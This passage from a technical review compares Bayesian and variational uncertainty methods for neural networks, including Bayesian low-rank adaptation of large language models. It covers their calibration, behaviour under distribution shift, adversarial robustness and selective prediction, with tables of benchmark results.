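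None of the main experiments uses shifted test data, and Wieczorek and colleagues leave OOD detection to future work. They fit the correction factors on familiar data, so the factors may have the same limitation as an ordinary temperature. A shifted input can change the signals' variances and the errors that the factors are supposed to cancel.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can also choose the shift, by making a change to an image that may be too small to see but causes the network to misclassify it. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) argued that Bayesian networks resist a common class of attacks that use the gradient of the loss to find such changes. It proved that the average gradient over the posterior vanishes in the limit of large data, and reported that two popular attacks failed in practice. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner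 and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that even fairly simple attacks broke networks trained with modern approximate methods and with HMC, both by changing the predicted labels and by defeating the use of uncertainty to detect attacks or unfamiliar inputs. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had claimed robustness. The average calibration expected from Bayes' rule does not protect against these attacks, because the attacker looks for inputs on which the network is wrong.

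### Matching compute, tuning and type of shift

Ovadia et al. and Seligmann et al. agree that, for convolutional image classifiers under substantial shift, an ensemble usually predicts better and is better calibrated than a single mean-field variational network. However, they do not compare the two using equal compute. In Ovadia et al.'s 2019 CIFAR-10 experiments, the ensemble required training 10 networks and the variational method only one, but each prediction took 10 forward passes with the ensemble and 128 with the variational network. The better choice could therefore depend on whether compute is more limited during training or prediction.

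Ensembles of ordinary networks and ensembles of Bayesian ones are the closest match in compute, since both require training several networks. In experiments by Seligmann and colleagues, the Bayesian ensembles were slightly better at classifying images and generally better calibrated at estimating wealth. Weight uncertainty therefore seems to help an ensemble, though it rarely replaces one. The difference in compute was largest in Mohan and Scaife's radio-galaxy study, where HMC took seven days, enough time to train about 250 Bayes by Backprop networks one after another. The study did not test an ensemble.

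Tuning is harder to equalise across methods. Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method with an automated search, but the variational networks also needed architecture changes and carefully chosen initial values before they would train. Their poor results on the advertising data could therefore be due to the objective, the optimiser or too little tuning. IVON should have reduced this problem, but its results on WILDS varied widely between tasks.

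Variational methods beat ordinary deep ensembles on rotated digits, in accuracy on the text tasks, and in calibration on the wealth estimates. In earlier sections, IBVI also beat ordinary deep ensembles on corrupted images, and VIDS-Seg did so on infant hearts. But IBVI has no KL penalty, and VIDS-Seg's prior depends on the test input. The variational network of Ovadia and colleagues learned its prior's widths on CIFAR-10, and Mohan and Scaife used a cold posterior. Few of these comparisons therefore test a fixed prior with the KL weight that Bayes' rule prescribes, so they cannot settle whether that combination is better or worse than these variations.

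The studies also measured different things. Ovadia et al. and Seligmann et al. measured calibration on shifted inputs with known labels, while the radio-galaxy and chest X-ray studies measured only whether unfamiliar inputs could be distinguished from familiar ones.

Even the results for temperature scaling conflict. It became much worse under corruption in the 2019 experiments, but Wenger and colleagues found that it gave consistently good uncertainty estimates on heavily corrupted images. Most of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the 2019 CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, so the starting weights may matter more than the choice between a variational method and one that needs less compute.

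## Does the answer change for large pretrained models?

Most of the image networks discussed so far started from random weights and learned everything from their training set. Users of large language models usually start from a network that a developer has already trained on a vast amount of text, and sometimes images and sound. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own task. Because fine-tuning changes only a small part of the network, a posterior based on those examples describes uncertainty about the change but leaves out uncertainty about what the model learned before.

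### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large models cheaply, leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and r = 8. W₀ then has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training starts with B = 0, so the adapter, BA, has no effect at first.

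A zero-mean prior has a different effect when a pretrained model is adapted. In a network trained from scratch, a weight that the data don't constrain is random under the posterior, and such weights caused HMC's failures on corrupted images. In an adapted model, an unconstrained weight keeps its pretrained value plus some noise. Where the fine-tuning data don't determine the adapter, the predictions therefore stay close to those of the pretrained model, which may already handle blurred images or unusual wording well.

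Predictions sampled from the adapter stay close to the pretrained model's even when that model is wrong. Suppose it answers a yes/no question incorrectly with a logit of 4, or a confidence of 0.98. An adapter that adds N(0, 1) noise to the logit lowers the average confidence only to about 0.97. Centring the prior on the pretrained weights has some evidence behind it, unlike centring it on zero for an untrained network, but the prior's width is still a guess about how far fine-tuning should move the weights.

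### Three distributions over an adapter

BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) gives each entry of A an independent Gaussian and trains B as an ordinary matrix. If both factors were random, BA would be zero only on average at the start, and single draws would disturb the pretrained model's outputs. A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise E for the minibatch, and flip its signs at random for each example so that the examples do not all share one draw.
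2. Compute A = M + G²E entry by entry, where M holds the means and G² the standard deviations.
3. Add the KL penalty on A, which has a closed form, to the loss on the minibatch.
4. Update M, G and B by backpropagation.

Wang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to variational inference over the full matrix W, with a prior centred on W₀. Under that prior, each column of W has covariance σₚ²BBᵀ, where σₚ is the prior standard deviation of the entries of A. Training changes B, so the prior on W is not fixed.

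If the weight from the earlier example, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, is an entry of A with an N(0, 1) prior, its penalty is 1.93 nats. Halving B and doubling the entry's mean and standard deviation lowers the penalty to 1.63 nats without changing the distribution of W or any prediction. Training can therefore reduce the KL by rescaling B, which in effect fits the prior's width to the data.

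The KL budget is also very tight. OpenBookQA has 4,957 elementary science questions for training, each with four answer choices. A perfect fit improves the log-likelihood over uniform guessing by only 4,957 × ln 4, or about 6,900 nats. In Llama-3.1-8B, BLoB's version of A has 2.1 million random entries, so the budget is about 0.003 nats per entry. Wang and colleagues re-weight the KL term to balance it against the fit.

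The second method trains the adapter with IVON. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim et al., 2024) reported that this improved accuracy by 2.8% and ECE by 4.6% over AdamW for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. A longer study, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim et al., 2025), learned Gaussian distributions over both A and B, each with a zero-mean Gaussian prior. Neither prior depends on the other factor, so the implied prior on W is fixed, though it is not Gaussian because it involves a product of two Gaussian variables.

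After training, they set the 10% of adapter entries with the largest variances to zero, a step they call uncertainty-guided pruning. This improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Bayesian averaging would instead keep drawing those entries at random. Like the EmpCov prior, pruning assumes that whatever the data leave undetermined has no effect.

In July 2026 a sparse method moved the randomness from the weights to masks. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, write the adapted matrix as

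W = W₀ + B diag(z) A

where each of the r entries of z is 1 or 0 and switches one component of the adapter on or off. Each entry has a fixed Bernoulli prior with probability p₀ and its own learned probability under q. A and B have single values and no prior. The method learns the probabilities through a smooth approximation like the one in Concrete Dropout.

Llama-3.1-8B needs only 520 of these masks. With p₀ = 0.5, their total KL cannot exceed 360 nats, which is small enough to keep the penalty at full weight in the objective. However, the prior's mean is W₀ + p₀BA rather than the pretrained weights W₀, so it already includes half of the adapter's learned update BA.

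Zhang and colleagues also compared the learned masks with random ones that switched off a fixed number of components. The best number differed between data sets, and on two of the three, the best-calibrated settings lost a lot of accuracy. Learned probabilities did better than any fixed number.

### Results on familiar questions

The table averages results for all three methods over the same six sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, mostly about commonsense reasoning and elementary science. The test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Laplace fits a Gaussian around an adapter after ordinary training, and NLL is negative log-likelihood. The Llama2-7B results come from Wang and colleagues, the Llama-3.2-3B results from Cong and colleagues, and the Llama-3.1-8B results from Zhang and colleagues.

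| Base model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 18.1% | 1.53 |
| Llama2-7B | Ensemble | 77.3% | 19.3% | 1.48 |
| Llama2-7B | Laplace | 76.8% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama2-7B | BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Laplace | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BLoB | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
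| Llama-3.2-3B | IVON | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 12.1% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ensemble | 85.8% | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Laplace | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rank masks | 85.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is badly overconfident, and every variational method reduces calibration error by almost half or more. IVON is the most accurate on Llama-3.2-3B, but BLoB and Laplace are better calibrated there. Some of the improvement does not come from averaging over weights. With only the mean weights, BLoB has an ECE of 12.1% on Llama2-7B and IVON has an ECE of 13.3% on Llama-3.2-3B, both well below ordinary fine-tuning.

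Ensembles do much worse here than on images. Their members all start from the same pretrained network and differ only in their adapters, so they may not disagree enough to correct the overconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues likewise found no benefit from ensembles when they fine-tuned a language model. The ensemble for Llama2-7B also had only three members. Its calibration figures are approximate, because the paper's two results tables swap its OpenBookQA figures with MAP's. Storage is no longer a serious objection to ensembles, because ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B add less than 1% to the size of the base model.

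None of these three papers compares its method with temperature scaling. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, using Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB at every size, and ordinary fine-tuning became better calibrated as the base model grew. They conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

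Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) have since used the Gym's code for their own comparison in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*. The table gives their results for OpenBookQA with Qwen3-4B and for yes/no questions about medical scans (SLAKE) with Qwen3-VL-4B, a version that accepts images. ScalaBL, which Samplawski and colleagues developed, resembles BLoB but has only r random numbers per layer.

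| Method | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE | NLL | SLAKE: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4% | 7.0% | 0.617 | 89.2% | 10.3% | 1.070 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0.293 | 89.2% | 3.6% | 0.278 |
| Ensemble | 91.6% | 5.8% | 0.459 | 90.0% | 8.4% | 0.660 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 9.3% | 0.317 | 89.4% | 6.6% | 0.283 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 2.8% | 0.299 | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.242 |
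| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 3.5% | 0.285 | 89.2% | 3.5% | 0.254 |

On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling matches the two variational methods. On SLAKE, both variational methods have slightly better log-likelihood than temperature scaling, and BLoB also has slightly better ECE, though the test set has only 355 questions. The variational methods need ten forward passes per prediction, compared with one for temperature scaling.

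These benchmarks may also leave too little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, Samplawski and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it. On a new task, matching a plotted curve to its formula, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%. In an active-learning test on this task, each method started with ten labelled examples and chose ten more per round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace achieved a better log-likelihood than the single-adapter methods. The two groups used different rules for choosing examples, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of their uncertainty. On a commonsense task, the advantage of Bayesian methods disappeared as the training set grew.

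### Results on shifted questions

Papers usually test distribution shift by fine-tuning a model on OpenBookQA and then giving it questions from other exams. The next table gives one average for the two ARC sets of school science questions, which the papers treat as a small shift, and another for college-level questions, which they treat as a large one. The college questions cover chemistry and physics for the first and last models, and three more subjects for Llama-3.2-3B.

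| Base model | Method | ARC: accuracy | ECE | NLL | College: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Ordinary | 70.7% | 19.3% | 1.04 | 34.7% | 25.7% | 1.61 |
| Llama2-7B | Ensemble | 71.3% | 7.0% | 0.78 | 37.2% | 14.8% | 1.34 |
| Llama2-7B | Laplace | 72.0% | 7.2% | 0.76 | 37.9% | 12.3% | 1.36 |
| Llama2-7B | BLoB | 72.0% | 7.5% | 0.72 | 38.2% | 14.0% | 1.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 74.8% | 22.3% | 1.92 | 42.1% | 34.2% | 2.16 |
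| Llama-3.2-3B | Laplace | 75.4% | 6.8% | 0.84 | 42.1% | 11.9% | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BLoB | 74.9% | 7.1% | 0.68 | 39.6% | 12.0% | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IVON | 76.5% | 11.9% | 0.78 | 41.8% | 12.0% | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 12.6% | 0.90 | 44.1% | 35.4% | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ensemble | 83.1% | 9.3% | 0.58 | 47.0% | 22.9% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Laplace | 84.1% | 7.8% | 1.14 | 47.2% | 13.8% | 1.28 |
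| Llama-3.1-8B | BLoB | 82.7% | 6.1% | 0.54 | 45.4% | 13.6% | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rank masks | 84.1% | 5.0% | 0.47 | 48.6% | 15.0% | 1.25 |

On the college questions, the variational methods are still far better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, but they no longer have an advantage over Laplace. Their probabilities are also of little use on these questions. A uniform guess over the four answers has a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, while the best result in the table is 1.25. BLoB on Llama2-7B does slightly worse than the uniform guess.

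Averaging over weights contributes little to IVON's improvement on these questions. Using only the mean weights gives an ECE of 13.1%, compared with 34.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and averaging over ten draws lowers IVON's ECE only to 12.0%. Cong and colleagues also tried colder posteriors at test time. Counting each example five times raised accuracy by about one percentage point and left the ECE almost unchanged.

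The ARC questions are a doubtful example of distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues' rank-mask model answered 81.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, and 81.7% after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. Accuracy falls much more on the college questions, but they are also harder, and a model may be uncertain about a hard question even from a familiar source. Users also rarely know what data a base model was pretrained on, and it may have included these exams. Samplawski and colleagues call this protocol a poor test of out-of-distribution performance for similar reasons.

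They propose tests with a clearer shift. In one, a model learns to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams and is then tested on equivalent circuits written as formulas, which changes the form of the input but not the reasoning. In another, they added noise to the SLAKE images and tested Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights. Accuracy and log-likelihood declined for every method as the noise grew. At the strongest level, ordinary fine-tuning still gave wrong answers with low entropy, while the wrong answers from BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace had much higher entropy.

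Temperature scaling was competitive on this test too, as it was on Wenger and colleagues' mostly pretrained networks. However, entropy on wrong answers is an incomplete measure, because a method that is less certain about everything also scores well on it.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Coverage, the share of questions it can answer without exceeding a given error rate, again measures how useful its confidence is for deciding when to decline.

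Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a 3-billion-weight model that accepts audio, on about 8,100 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover marine mammal calls, the order and timing of sounds, and everyday scenes. The table gives averages weighted by the number of test questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage at 1% error | At 5% | At 10% |
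|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 15.7% | 0.87 | 3.8% | 41.8% | 73.8% |
| IVON, mean weights | 81.0% | 11.2% | 0.67 | 16.6% | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| IVON, eight draws | 81.0% | 9.5% | 0.61 | 19.5% | 58.4% | 77.3% |

IVON lets the model answer many more questions at a 5% error rate than AdamW does, although their accuracy is nearly the same. Most of the gain again comes from the mean weights. The results at a 1% error rate are fragile. On the largest subset, with about 1,600 test questions, AdamW's coverage was 1.4%, or about 22 questions. Even one mistake in 22 answers exceeds the 1% limit, so a few confident errors could account for the result.

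Training length may also favour IVON. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports that, in models fine-tuned to answer questions about photographs, coverage at strict error limits starts to fall before accuracy does, with both AdamW and IVON. Using accuracy or validation loss to decide when to stop training therefore often means stopping too late for selective prediction. Chen trained every model for three passes and did not test whether AdamW would have done better with fewer.

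In the photograph experiments, IVON needed limits on gradient size because its curvature estimate often diverged without them. The experiments also used MC dropout for ViLT, one of the three models, so the ViLT results do not measure the effect of IVON alone. Wieczorek and colleagues did isolate the effect of drawing weights, and found that it greatly raised coverage on similar questions.

Chen's settings are far from standard Bayesian inference. The effective sample size was ten million, so each training question counted about 1,200 times, and the weight decay was zero, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. The results support training with weight noise, but they provide little evidence about a KL penalty to a fixed prior. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, and Chen compared IVON only with AdamW.

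### Free-form answers and numerical predictions

On multiple-choice tests, confidence can be defined as the probability of one option. A written answer can be correct in many wordings, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of confidence. For the TriviaQA quiz, Zhang and colleagues instead drew several masks, generated an answer with each, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, rank masks were more accurate than BLoB (66.9% against 64.4%), but BLoB had the lower ECE (4.5% against 5.2%). The two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.821 and 0.819).

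We still need a baseline in which one ordinary adapter generates several answers. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its answers can disagree even with fixed weights. Without this baseline, we cannot tell how much of the useful disagreement comes from uncertainty about the weights.

Cong and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, but they measured accuracy. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, generated 32 solutions to each test problem and took the most common final answer. The model solved 66.9% of the problems with AdamW's weights, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% with four sets of weights drawn from q, each used to generate eight of the 32 solutions. When the task was writing short Python programs, the methods scored about the same.

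Numerical predictions offer a cleaner test because the size of an error is easy to measure. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) makes the noise in the adapter depend on the input. The researchers used this method to predict the band gap (an electronic property) of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. The method's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the actual errors than that of an ensemble of adapters.

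### What the draws have in common

In all of these methods, every draw from q contains the same pretrained weights. BLoB's draws also share B, so the output of the layer with 4,096 outputs can vary across draws in at most eight directions, which are the same for every input. Bayes' rule guarantees calibration here only if such a small change to the pretrained model can produce the right function. The earlier model that allowed only straight lines was confidently wrong because it could not produce the right function.

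A mistake from pretraining may therefore appear in every draw. If the base model has learned a wrong drug dose and the fine-tuning data don't include that drug, the draws will disagree about the dose only if the adapter's noise affects it. An ensemble of adapters has the same weakness. Its members would need different pretrained models to disagree independently about the dose, and pretraining several large models takes far more compute than training several adapters.
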